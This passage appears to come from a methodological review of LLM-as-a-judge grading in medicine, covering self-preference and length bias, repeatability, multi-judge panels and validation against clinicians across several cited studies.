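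The same study shows that leniency can easily look like self-preference. Gemma 3 gave answers from its predecessor, Gemma 2, an average of 3.80 out of 5, while physicians gave them 2.95. But the apparent bias disappears in the fixed-answer comparison, where Gemma 3 scored both Gemma 2's answers and everyone else's 0.41 points higher than the other five judges did.

### The French study

In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge's agreement with a clinician depends on which model wrote the answer. Five small models each answered 100 French medical questions. A neurovascular physician and five judges each decided whether each of the 500 answers was equivalent to a reference answer. A second clinician checked only ten of the physician's labels and agreed with nine.

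Agreement with the physician depended on which model wrote the answers. GPT-5.1, for instance, matched the physician on 71% of one model's answers and 87% of another's. But the models also differed in how often they were right, so a judge that rejected every answer would have matched the physician on 63% of the first model's answers and 85% of the second's.

It is more informative to look at right and wrong answers separately. Three of the writers were wordy, averaging 1,620 to 1,909 characters per answer, and two were brief, averaging 121 and 296. Adding up the study's results for each group gives the share of answers that each judge accepted as equivalent:

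| Judge | Wrong answers, wordy writers | Wrong answers, brief writers | Right answers, wordy writers | Right answers, brief writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 3% | 32% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16% | 3% | 49% | 32% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 18% | 8% | 59% | 48% |
| MedGemma 27B | 39% | 15% | 80% | 52% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 95% | 49% | 100% | 93% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, after training | 41% | 5% | 75% | 34% |

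Every judge accepted a larger share of wrong answers from the wordy models than from the two brief ones, and all but GPT-5.1 did the same with right answers. This is consistent with a preference for length, but the brief models had also been fine-tuned and may have differed in other ways. A long wrong answer may also mention the right fact somewhere, so a judge could accept an answer that a physician would reject.

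Belmadani and colleagues also suggest that the Qwen judge favoured Qwen's answers, because it agreed with the physician most closely on those. But GPT-5.1 and MedGemma also had their highest F1 scores, which fall when a judge rejects right answers or accepts wrong ones, on the answers from the ordinary Qwen model, so those answers may have been easier to grade.

#### Training a small judge

Before training, Phi-3.5-mini, the smallest judge, accepted 409 of the 500 answers, although only 150 were right. The researchers trained it on 184 examples. The physician had labelled 100 of these, and the researchers made the rest by swapping answers between questions and having GPT-4o paraphrase reference answers. They first trained the model to reproduce the labels, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts and penalise wrong ones.

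The judge's accuracy rose from 47.0% to 54.2% after the first stage and 71.4% after the second, but always answering "not equivalent" would have scored 70%. The trained judge had mostly learned to reject more answers, and the share of right answers it accepted fell from 98% to 63%. Its F1 score rose from 52.6% to 57.1%, though this gain could be due to chance.

The judge's accuracy varied almost as much across the five writers after training (59% to 85%) as before (36% to 63%). The trained judge still accepted wrong answers from the wordy writers about eight times as often as from the brief ones.

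### Checking for these preferences

The easiest precaution is to choose a judge from a different family than any of the models it grades. A different model from the same company isn't enough. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) found that some judges also gave higher ratings to other models from their own family, and *Clinician-Level Agreement Without Clinical Caution* (Philipp and colleagues, 2026) found the same in medical grading. If every major family is in the comparison, Answer Rank Bias can at least show how much each judge favours its own model.

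Hiding the authors' names takes no effort, but the names can also appear in the answers. A program should remove phrases such as "as an AI model made by Google", along with staff signatures if the comparison includes answers written by people. Formatting can also reveal the author, so it helps to convert all answers to plain text unless formatting is one of the criteria.

Length bias needs a separate test, because comparing only answers of similar length would exclude cases where the longer answer is better. One test is to write the same answer at two lengths. Answer B to the warfarin question has three short sentences. A version four times as long, with the same facts and no new advice, should get the same scores for accuracy, safety and completeness. If the judge picks the longer version in 70 of 100 such pairs, the result is very unlikely to be due to chance. An even easier test is to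 give the judge long answers to the wrong questions, as Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues did.

For medicine, the most important test is whether good writing hides a dangerous error. Zhao, Oh and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes gave high accuracy scores to well-structured answers with false statements about how a disease works or runs in families. To test for this, a clinician can take a correct answer and change one fact that matters, such as "avoid ibuprofen" to "ibuprofen is fine". A writer then produces a polished and a plain version of both, without changing any other facts:

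| | Polished | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | should pass | should pass |
| One dangerous error | should fail | should fail |

If the judge catches 45 of 50 errors in the plain versions but only 30 of 50 in the polished ones, the polished style makes it miss a third of the errors it could otherwise detect. The test also needs the correct versions, because a judge that failed every answer would catch all the errors. The hardest comparison is between the polished version with the error and the plain correct one, which is the choice between answers A and B.

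## Repeating the grading and using several judges

Grading the same answer again, unchanged, is a simpler test than those for position, length and style, which all change something about the answers. It measures repeatability, or how closely a judge's scores for the same answer match. It needs no clinicians, but it can't show whether the scores are right.

Suppose a clinician gives answer A, which approves of ibuprofen with warfarin, 1 out of 5 for safety, and two judges each grade it five times:

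| | Five safety scores | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Judge Y | 1, 2, 1, 1, 2 | 1.4 | 0.55 |

Judge X is perfectly repeatable but passes a dangerous answer every time, while Judge Y is less repeatable but, with a pass mark of 3, fails that answer every time. The judge in LLMEval-Med varied by only 0.99% over five scorings, but this doesn't show that its scores were correct, since a judge like X would not vary at all.

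### What makes scores move

There are four common causes, and each needs its own test:

| Cause | What it is | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | a setting for how often the model picks a less likely next word | grade the same answers several times at each setting |
| Random seed | the number that determines the model's random choices | keep the temperature fixed and change only the seed |
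| Prompt wording | different instructions with the same meaning | write several versions and run each one several times |
| Model version | the company updates or replaces the model | grade a stored set of answers with the old and new versions |

The prompt and version tests need repeated runs because some scores would change even with the same prompt and version. In the German audit, some verdicts changed when only the seed was different.

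Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the randomness, but not every model allows it. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, all the judges ran at 0 except GPT-5.6 Luna, which accepts only 1.0. The researchers also requested the models by names without a version date. This is common, but the same program could be using a different judge a few months later.

For numerical scores, a useful summary is the typical standard deviation of one answer's scores over repeated runs. For verdicts, it is the share of answers that get more than one verdict. Both should be calculated for each criterion, because changes in different criteria can cancel out:

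| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Communication | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Overall mean | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The overall score looks perfectly stable, yet the answer passes or fails on safety depending on the run.

### Four judges under two protocols

Baek, Hur and Kim (2026) measured several of these effects at once in *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*. Four open models recommended drug treatment for 16 invented patients with type 2 diabetes. The same models then graded all the recommendations on seven questions about topics such as dosing and side effects. Across every combination of prompt and repeated run, there were 82,944 grading sessions.

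The judges graded each recommendation under two protocols:

- With a rubric, the judge received a list of what a good recommendation for that patient should contain, which three diabetes specialists had checked. It gave each item 0, 1 or 2 points, and the score was the total as a percentage of the maximum.
- Without a rubric, the judge relied on its own medical knowledge and gave a single score from 0 to 100. The prompt described only what different ranges of scores meant.

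The two protocols therefore differ in format as well as in medical content, and the study can't separate the two effects.

#### How much the prompt mattered

The researchers varied three parts of the judge's prompt. The first was strictness. A strict prompt required explicit patient-specific details for full marks, while a lenient one also accepted implied ones. Moving from lenient to strict lowered the judges' average scores by 1.3 to 3.5 points without a rubric and by 4.2 to 8.2 points with one. Some of this drop is intended, because the strict prompt sets a higher standard.

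Instructions to reason in steps or to simulate three internal judges changed average scores by at most 2.7 points, and usually by less than 1. Changing the order of the prompt's sections had even less effect, with an average standard deviation of under one point in either protocol.

(One analysis attributes 22% of the unexplained variation on one question to section order. But it attributes exactly the same amount to repeated runs, so the statistical model probably couldn't tell the two apart.)

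#### How stable each judge was

The judges ran three times in each condition, always at a temperature of 0.7:

| Judge | Mean score, no rubric | Mean score, rubric | Standard deviation between runs, no rubric | Standard deviation between runs, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 84.4 | 38.7 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| GLM-5 | 76.0 | 51.2 | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 71.5 | 40.7 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| Nemotron 3 | 73.0 | 50.7 | 5.7 | 12.6 |

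Gemma was the most repeatable judge under both protocols, but it was the most generous of the four without a rubric and the strictest with one. Nemotron became much less stable with the rubric, so a repeatability figure applies only to the protocol used to measure it.

The scores also depended heavily on which model was the judge. Without a rubric, Gemma scored the same recommendations about 13 points higher than Qwen did. This difference is nearly as large as the average gap between the good and poor recommendations in the study, so a hospital that changed judges between two tests could mistake the higher scores for an improvement in its chatbot.

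#### Whether good answers still scored higher

To create a difference in quality, the researchers gave the models reference documents for only half of the recommendations. Recommendations written with the documents scored higher under both protocols, by 10 to 17 points without a rubric, depending on the question, and by 20 to 72 points with one.

On average, the rubric made the gap between good and poor recommendations about 3.5 times as large. The noise grew by a smaller factor, as even Nemotron's standard deviation between runs only a little more than doubled.

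However, the test's design caused part of the larger gap. The documents and the rubrics covered the same decisions and drew on the same guidelines, so a model given the documents had, in effect, been given much of the content that earned points. No clinicians graded the recommendations, so the study doesn't show which protocol gave the more accurate scores.

The rubric probably did help on the question about Korean insurance rules. Recommendations written without the documents got 68 points from judges without a rubric and 7 from judges with one. The judges without the rubric apparently didn't know the rules well enough to notice what was missing.

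### What averaging can and cannot do

If a single score varies by chance with a standard deviation of σ, the average of n independent runs has a standard deviation of σ/√n, so halving the noise takes four runs. With a rubric, Nemotron would need 16 runs to reduce its standard deviation from 12.6 to 3.2, which is roughly Gemma's standard deviation for a single run.

Averaging doesn't reduce an error that occurs in every run. Suppose a judge scores safety one point too high on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6 between runs:

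| Runs | Average error | Standard deviation of the mean | 95% range around the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.0 | 0.6 | ±1.2 |
| 9 | +1.0 | 0.2 | ±0.4 |

The range is usually wide enough to include the correct score after one run but not after nine, so repeating the grading has made a wrong score look more certain.

Repeating an identical prompt also repeats any error the prompt causes, so repeated runs are more useful if the rubric is in a different order each time, as in the experiments by Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues.

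Using several judge models can reduce errors that are specific to one model, but only if the others don't make them too. If k judges are equally noisy and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, the variance of their average is:

σ² × (r + (1 − r) / k)

If the judges' errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), averaging nine judges' scores reduces the error variance to 11% of a single judge's. With r = 0.4, it reduces the variance only to 47%, and no number of judges can bring it below 40%. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that every judge makes on every answer, such as overrating safety by a point.

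### MedHELM's jury

The best-known medical panel is part of MedHELM, a suite of 37 benchmarks that Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe in *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*. Thirteen of the benchmarks require free text, including clinical notes and answers to patients. A panel of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B grades these texts.

Each judge rates three criteria from 1 to 5:

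- accuracy: the text is factually correct and follows medical guidelines;
- completeness: it covers every part of the request;
- clarity: it is well organised and easy to understand.

The final score is the plain mean of all nine ratings. (One benchmark, which has no reference answer, replaces completeness with structure.)

An earlier version of the study, by Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025), includes the prompt for grading clinical notes. The prompt contains the doctor's conversation with the patient, the note and a reference note to consult "when needed". It labels only the ends of the scale, as "very poor" and "excellent". The judge has to explain each score, but the output format puts the score first, so the explanation can't influence it.

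The jury has no separate safety criterion, and averaging can hide a danger that only one judge notices. Suppose two judges miss the danger in answer A and each give it 4 for accuracy, 4 for completeness and 5 for clarity. The third notices it and gives 1, 2 and 5. The final score is the average of all nine scores, 34/9, or about 3.8 out of 5.

#### Agreement with clinicians

Twenty clinicians rated 56 texts on the same three criteria, with at least two clinicians per text. These are the ICCs, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

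| Texts | Jury and clinicians | Clinicians with each other |
|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 0.47 (0.10 to 0.69) | 0.43 (0.30 to 0.59) |
| 31 clinical notes | 0.31 (0 to 0.67) | 0.46 (0.20 to 0.95) |
| 25 answers to patients | 0.63 (0.15 to 0.83) | 0.52 (0.50 to 0.53) |

Bedi and colleagues conclude that the jury agreed with clinicians more closely than clinicians agreed with each other. But the intervals overlap almost completely, and the jury's figure was lower on clinical notes. The comparison also favours the jury, because its scores were compared with the clinicians' average, which is less noisy than the individual ratings used in the last column.

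This version of the ICC describes the average of two raters, so both figures are higher than the single-rater equivalents, which are about 0.31 for the jury and 0.27 for the clinicians. The researchers also rescaled every rater's scores to remove differences in leniency, so overrating every answer would not lower the jury's ICC.

Simpler measures did nearly as well. BERTScore reached 0.44 on all 56 texts and 0.67 on the answers to patients, slightly above the jury. The researchers averaged the three criteria before calculating the ICCs, so the ICCs don't show whether the jury and the clinicians agreed about accuracy.

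#### Whether it needed three judges

The judges differed in strictness. Claude's average accuracy score was 3.91, compared with 4.25 for Llama and 4.36 for GPT-4o. All three gave nearly full marks for clarity (4.74 to 4.97), so that criterion raised the final scores but did little to separate good texts from bad ones.

Bedi and colleagues compared the rankings from seven juries to test whether the choice of judges mattered. The average rank correlation was above 0.85 on 11 of the 13 benchmarks, but only 0.54 on the lowest.

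The seven combinations are described as three-judge juries, but no number of judges gives exactly seven groups of three. Three judges can, however, be combined in seven ways if groups of any size count: three single judges, three pairs and the full jury. If those were the seven, a single judge often ranked the models much as the full jury did.

### Why a panel may not beat its best judge

A panel can be less accurate than its best judge even when the judges make independent errors. If one judge is right 90% of the time and two are right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 86.8% of the time, because the two weaker judges sometimes outvote the better one. With three independent judges that are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, the vote is still right 80% of the time.

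Different language-model judges make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on non-medical reasoning questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another. The majority answer from 100 people counted as correct.

| Dataset | Majority vote of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
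| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |

Kohli also calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

On the first dataset, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. The first five alone were worth about 2.0. More complicated ways of combining the votes helped little, even when they used the correct answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar limit mathematically for judges with equal accuracy and equally correlated errors.

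Even unanimous verdicts were sometimes wrong. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 questions in the first dataset, and they were right on 90.9% of these. If their errors had been independent, they would have been right on almost 100%.

But Kohli could identify the best judge only because the correct answers were available. On the first dataset the nine judges averaged 67.5%, so the panel was 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random. The best judge also changed, from Qwen3-32B on the first dataset to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second.

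*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found similar overlap among judges on nine datasets, one of them from HealthBench. It compared judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with Jev, a model that returns only a probability for each permitted answer. On the errors Jev was most confident about, the other judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if errors were independent. The judges also agreed more with each other than with the human raters on all seven datasets graded mainly on scales, none of which were medical.

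There is less medical evidence on panels, but a majority vote of three judges brought no clear benefit in the German audit. Judges from different companies can evidently make the same mistakes.

### When a panel is worth its cost

At May 2025 prices, the maximum cost of grading a model with MedHELM's jury ranged from $766 to $960. GPT-4o mini's answers cost at most $39 to produce and $766 to grade. At the prices Bedi and colleagues list, using Llama as the only judge would have cost less than an eighth as much as using the full jury.

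A panel makes most sense when nobody knows which judge is best for the task. It also helps when the comparison includes every major model family, which leaves no neutral judge. If one of three judges overrates its own model's answers by 0.9 points and the others don't, the panel's average for those answers is only 0.3 points too high. Averaging doesn't reduce a preference that all three judges share, such as one for long answers.

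Disagreement within a panel can also be more useful than the panel's average score. If one judge gives answer A a 1 for accuracy and two give it a 4, a clinician should read the answer. Some disagreements will come from the rubric rather than the answer, as in the health-checkup study by Kim, Lee and Cheon, where the four judges didn't agree on when a criterion applied. Because judges share errors, unanimous approval isn't a reason to skip a safety check.

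A cheaper design has one judge grade everything and sends only its uncertain verdicts to a second judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested this with Jev as the first judge and found that it saved money but added at most 2.7 points of accuracy over the best single judge. Even that gain required cut-offs chosen with knowledge of the correct answers.

If clinicians have graded a sample and one judge clearly matches them best, using that judge alone is probably better than using all three. The money saved could pay for repeated runs with different rubric orders, or for more of the clinicians' time.

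## Checking the judge against clinicians

Several judges can agree with each other and all be wrong, so at some point clinicians have to grade some of the same answers. A sound check goes roughly like this:

1. Collect the answers. Take a random sample of those the judge will grade in practice, and add extra ones that are likely to be bad.
2. Give the clinicians and the judge the same rubric. Refine the judge's prompt on a separate practice set, then stop changing it.
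3. Have at least two clinicians, and preferably more, grade each answer independently. They shouldn't know each other's grades, the judge's grades or which model wrote the answer.
4. Measure how well the clinicians agree on each criterion before they discuss anything.
5. Settle a reference grade for each answer, by vote or by discussion, and keep the original grades.
6. Run the judge and compare it with the reference grades, one criterion at a time.
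7. Read the answers on which the judge and the clinicians disagree.

The first step is to measure how well the clinicians agree with each other, because that sets the standard for the judge. A kappa of 0.5 between judge and clinicians is poor if the clinicians reach 0.8 among themselves, but respectable if they reach only 0.5.

### Finding enough bad answers

A random sample of a good chatbot's answers contains few bad ones. If 3% of the chatbot's answers are unsafe, clinicians who read 200 answers will find about six unsafe ones, which is too few to estimate how often the judge misses an unsafe answer.

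Extra bad answers can come from weaker models or from clinicians planting errors in good answers, but planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. Genovese and colleagues describe a test by Diekmann and colleagues in which five open models, acting as judges, caught almost all of 35 answers written to contradict medical consensus. On 1,080 ordinary answers, the same models matched the clinicians' labels for missing content only 68% of the time.

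Another source is the judge itself, since the answers it flags are more likely to be bad. This is efficient, but it distorts the result unless the calculation corrects for it. Suppose a judge grades 1,000 answers, and clinicians read 50 of those it flagged and 50 of those it passed:

| | All answers | Read by clinicians | Unsafe among those read | Estimated unsafe in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
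| Judge flagged | 100 | 50 | 40 | 80 |
| Judge passed | 900 | 50 | 2 | 36 |

Among the answers the clinicians read, the judge flagged 40 of the 42 unsafe ones, or 95%. That rate is too high for the full set, because the clinicians read half of the answers the judge flagged but only one in 18 of those it passed. In the full set, the judge flagged an estimated 80 of 116 unsafe answers, or 69%.

Adding bad answers also raises kappa. Take a judge that catches 90% of bad answers and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. Its kappa is 0.80 if half the answers are bad but only 0.43 if 5% are, although its error rates are the same in both cases. Reporting the catch rate and the false-alarm rate alongside kappa therefore helps.

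### How many unsafe answers the test needs

Suppose the sample contains ten unsafe answers and the judge catches all ten. A judge that misses 26% of unsafe answers would still do this about 5% of the time, since 0.74 to the tenth power is 0.05. The result therefore rules out only miss rates above about 26%, with 95% confidence. For a judge that catches all n unsafe answers, the upper bound on its miss rate is:

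bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When n is large, this is close to 3/n.

| Unsafe answers caught | Miss rate in the test | Upper bound on the true miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 0% | 26% |
| 20 of 20 | 0% | 14% |
| 60 of 60 | 0% | 5% |
| 57 of 60 | 5% | 12% |
| 300 of 300 | 0% | 1% |

If 3% of answers are unsafe, clinicians would have to read about 2,000 random answers to find 60 unsafe ones. Those 60 also need to contain different errors. If they all wrongly allow ibuprofen with warfarin, they don't test whether the judge would detect a tenfold dosing error.

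### Where judges came close to clinicians

#### Summaries of patients' records

Much of the confidence in medical judges comes from research with PDSQI-9, the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument. Eight of its items use five-point scales to rate whether a summary of a patient's records is cited, accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible, succinct and synthesised. The ninth is a yes-or-no item on whether the summary contains stigmatising language. PDSQI-9 adapts an older instrument, which was made for doctors' notes and wasn't designed to catch invented facts. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) tested PDSQI-9 on summaries of real records from several specialties, and the agreement between clinicians (ICC) was 0.867.

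In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford and colleagues reused 200 of those summaries, which seven people had graded. They developed their judges on 160 and tested them on the other 40. The best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, had five worked examples in its prompt and graded each test summary seven times. The ICC between the median of its seven scores and the median of the seven human scores was 0.818, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.772 to 0.854.

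That is a strong result, but a hospital that runs the judge once per summary shouldn't expect the same figure, because a median of seven scores is less noisy than a single score. The interval is surprisingly narrow. With one score for each of 40 summaries, it would run from about 0.68 to 0.90. The calculation probably pooled about 440 scores across all the attributes, which can raise the ICC. If nearly every summary is comprehensible and few are well synthesised, a judge can match much of the variation in the scores just by rating synthesis lower than comprehensibility, even if it can't tell good summaries from bad ones.

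Croxford and colleagues also replaced one of the human graders with the judge and found no significant change in the ICC. But the other six human graders remained, so a somewhat worse judge might also have passed this test. On a second task, which used 31 summaries listing patients' current problems, the judge's ICC was 0.710.

#### Questions from surgical patients

The best result on real patients' questions comes from a Mayo Clinic chatbot that answers questions before and after surgery. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge on 1,285 exchanges with 112 patients. Two physicians independently labelled each exchange and resolved disagreements, with a third physician if necessary. The label combined two decisions: whether the chatbot should answer the message, and whether it had responded properly.

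The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, made the same two decisions in the same order. It also had the hospital's approved patient-education material, so it didn't need to rely on memory. The researchers refined its prompt on 132 simulated questions and then left it unchanged. It gave the same label as the physicians in 93.1% of exchanges, with a kappa of 0.852. These are the results for whether the response was right:

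| | Judge: correct | Judge: faulty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: correct | 878 | 50 | 928 |
| Physicians: faulty | 35 | 322 | 357 |

The judge flagged 90% of the faulty responses and 5% of the correct ones. In half of the 50 false alarms, it marked the response as too vague about what the patient had asked, such as timing. Some of those flags may have been reasonable.

The chatbot and the judge use the same model, which could make the judge lenient, but any misses this caused are already counted among the 35. A bigger limitation is that "faulty" covers everything from wrong advice to sending a patient to the emergency department unnecessarily, so the judge might have caught more than 90% of the dangerous responses or far fewer. Its record on the rarest label is also uncertain, because the physicians found only 33 exchanges in which the chatbot had answered something it should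 have declined. The judge agreed on 28 of these, or 85%, with a confidence interval of 73% to 97%. The reported intervals are probably too narrow, because each patient contributed about eleven exchanges on average and these may resemble each other.

#### Exam questions

On the German flashcard questions, the best judge agreed with the physicians' majority grade almost as well as individual physicians did on average. Philipp and colleagues had all ten physicians grade five answers to each of 200 questions. Each physician's agreement with the majority of the other nine gave a mean kappa of 0.709. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 against the majority of all ten. The other eight judges ranged from 0.327 to 0.616, so agreement depends heavily on the choice of model.

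But Gemini 3 Flash never abstained on any of the 19,000 answers in the full benchmark, while the median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. The kappas leave out abstentions, so they don't penalise a judge for guessing where a physician would have declined to grade. (Two of the smallest judges did abstain fairly often, but about as much on easy questions as on hard ones.)

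### Where they didn't

#### Accurate but not complete

A judge can agree well with clinicians on one criterion and poorly on another. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* (2026), Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues had two models judge answers to eye-health questions from YouTube comments, with a third model to break ties. A senior ophthalmologist and an ophthalmology resident then graded 640 of the answers, chosen so that the judges had marked about half as inaccurate.

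| Kappa | Judge and ophthalmologist | Judge and resident | Ophthalmologist and resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Empathy | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Completeness | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

On accuracy, the judge agreed with each doctor more closely than the doctors agreed with each other. But the senior ophthalmologist had written the reference answers that the judge used, which probably helped the judge match that doctor's grades. The judge agreed slightly less with the resident, who hadn't written them. All the agreement figures for accuracy would probably be lower on an ordinary sample with few inaccurate answers.

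The completeness result is more surprising because the criterion seems simple. An answer gets 3 if it addresses every medical question in the patient's message, 2 if it addresses some and 1 if it addresses none. The two doctors agreed less on completeness than on accuracy, so part of the problem may be deciding what counts as a separate question in a rambling message. This fits the study by DeLucia and colleagues, in which none of the usable rubrics reliably identified incomplete answers.

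#### Harsher than the radiologists

In *Multimodal Large Language Models for Prognostic Prediction in Cervical Cancer*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 compare model-written MRI reports with radiologists' reports on 14 items. Two senior radiologists then did the same for 18 of the 82 pairs. The radiologists' ICC with each other was 0.74. Claude's ICC was 0.22 with one radiologist, 0.25 with the other, and 0.28 with the grades the two radiologists agreed on after discussion.

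With only eighteen reports, the interval for the radiologists' own agreement is wide, from 0.30 to 0.92. The averages show the judge's error more clearly. The judge gave the reports an average of 0.648 out of 1, while the radiologists' agreed grades averaged 0.807, a difference of 0.159. The average absolute difference was also 0.159, which is possible only if the judge scored practically no report higher than the radiologists did.

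This version of the ICC counts a constant shift as disagreement, so much of the poor result may come from the judge's strictness. The judge might still have ranked the reports sensibly, but the study doesn't report a correlation that would show this. Subtracting the shift wouldn't fix the poor agreement on some individual items. The judge's weighted kappa with the radiologists was between 0.10 and 0.38 for the tumour's location, shape, cross-sectional size and uptake of contrast dye. It was 0.90 for whether the cancer had spread into the tissue beside the cervix, but that figure is based on only ten reports.

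#### Consistent but different from local clinicians

The broadest negative result comes from Rwanda. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), five models and local clinicians answered questions that community health workers had written to simulate requests for clinical advice. Six other Rwandan clinicians graded about 3,000 of the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. Two of them graded each answer independently and discussed any scores that differed by more than one point. Five LLM judges received the same rubric and four example gradings.

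The judges were highly consistent but agreed poorly with the clinicians:

| Pairs of graders | Mean weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| The same judge, run again | 0.90 |
| Two different judges | 0.53 |
| Two clinicians | 0.32 |
| A judge and a clinician | 0.22 |

The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, matched the clinicians on four of the 11 criteria. MedGemma matched them on three, GPT-5 on two, Gemini 2.5 Pro on one and GPT-OSS on none. GPT-5 was harsher than the clinicians on eight criteria, and Gemini was more lenient on eight. A panel with weights fitted to the clinicians' scores matched them on five criteria, while an equally weighted panel matched them on only one.

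Even "four of 11" may overstate agreement with the clinicians, because the test compares average scores rather than scores for individual answers. A judge matched if its expected score for a criterion was very likely within 0.2 points of the clinicians'. If the clinicians gave one answer a 2 and another a 4, and the judge gave them a 4 and a 2, the averages would be identical.

The judges gave almost every answer full marks for avoiding demographic bias, while the clinicians' ratings varied. All the judges except GPT-5 were also too lenient about irrelevant content. When the answers were in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language, the gap between the judges' scores and the clinicians' grew by 0.24 points for MedGemma and 0.12 for GPT-5, but shrank for GPT-OSS.

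### Why the average result isn't much use

In the 134-study review, Li and colleagues report a median raw agreement of 0.83 between judges and experts, a median kappa of 0.78 and a median correlation of 0.69. These medians are not directly comparable because each comes from a different small set of studies (13, 10 and 13 respectively). The tasks range from checking the quality of medical images to rating counselling sessions. Researchers may also be more likely to report agreement with experts when it is good.

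Results can also vary widely for a single judge. In one study in the review, a judge agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%. The first measure is much easier to meet, because when experts disagree on a yes-or-no question, any verdict agrees with at least one of them. In another study, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when it checked medical concepts, but 0.24 after the researchers altered them.

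### What separates high results from low ones

The individual studies are easier to interpret side by side. They use different coefficients, so each judge's figure is best compared with the clinicians' figure in the same row:

| Study | What the judge graded | Judge and clinicians | Clinicians with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaco and colleagues | chatbot replies to surgical patients | 0.85 | no comparable figure |
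| Croxford and colleagues | summaries of patients' records | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Bulla and colleagues | accuracy of eye-health answers | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Philipp and colleagues | answers to exam flashcards | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Bulla and colleagues | completeness of eye-health answers | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Gu and colleagues | MRI reports | 0.28 | 0.74 |
| Williams and colleagues | advice to health workers | 0.22 | 0.32 |

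Model strength doesn't explain the pattern. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest agreement in the table, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the Rwandan clinicians on only one criterion. Claude Opus 4.6, which is newer than both, did badly on the MRI reports.

The amount of discretion left to the judge probably matters more. At the Mayo Clinic, the judge chose between four labels, with rules for borderline cases and approved material to check against. In Rwanda, it scored qualities such as understanding of the local context from 1 to 5, with no local guidelines in the prompt. Williams and colleagues point out that HealthBench's developers, who used specific yes-or-no criteria, found that GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 criteria they tested. Model judges also tend to do well at narrow fact-checking. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* concludes that a panel of models can replicate experts'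 judgment when checking facts in clinical summaries, and Collaco and colleagues cite its kappa as about 0.81.

But explicit criteria alone aren't enough. The MRI rubric even specified the error in millimetres at which an answer would lose points, and agreement on tumour size was still poor. The completeness scale for eye-health answers was also explicit.

A judge also looks better when most answers get the same label. In the study by Diekmann and colleagues, the five judges matched the clinicians' labels 97.6% of the time on whether an answer agreed with scientific consensus, but almost every answer did agree. On empathy, they matched only 48.6% of the time. There is usually least evidence of a judge's accuracy on rare labels, which include the most serious harms.

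Finally, the result depends on who the clinicians are. The six Rwandan graders were general practitioners with three to five years' experience, chosen by the hospital and Rwanda's national health agency to represent frontline practice. Specialists from another country might have agreed with the judges more, but that wouldn't have made the judges more useful in Rwanda.

### When the clinicians disagree

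If clinicians disagree about an answer, a judge can't match all of them, so the researchers have to decide what counts as the correct grade.

Taking a majority vote is simple, but it makes the judge look better than a clinician even if they are equally good. Suppose every clinician is right about 90% of answers, their errors are independent, and the judge is also right about 90%:

- Two clinicians give the same yes-or-no grade 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time.
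- The majority of three clinicians is right 97.2% of the time.
- The judge matches that majority 0.9 × 0.972 + 0.1 × 0.028 = 88% of the time.

A report could truthfully say that the judge agreed with the panel more often (88%) than the clinicians agreed with each other (82%), even when the judge is no better than any of them. The MedHELM comparison has this problem. Philipp and colleagues' method largely avoids it by also comparing each physician with a panel. The panel must be fairly large, though, because if only two clinicians remain, there is no majority when they disagree.

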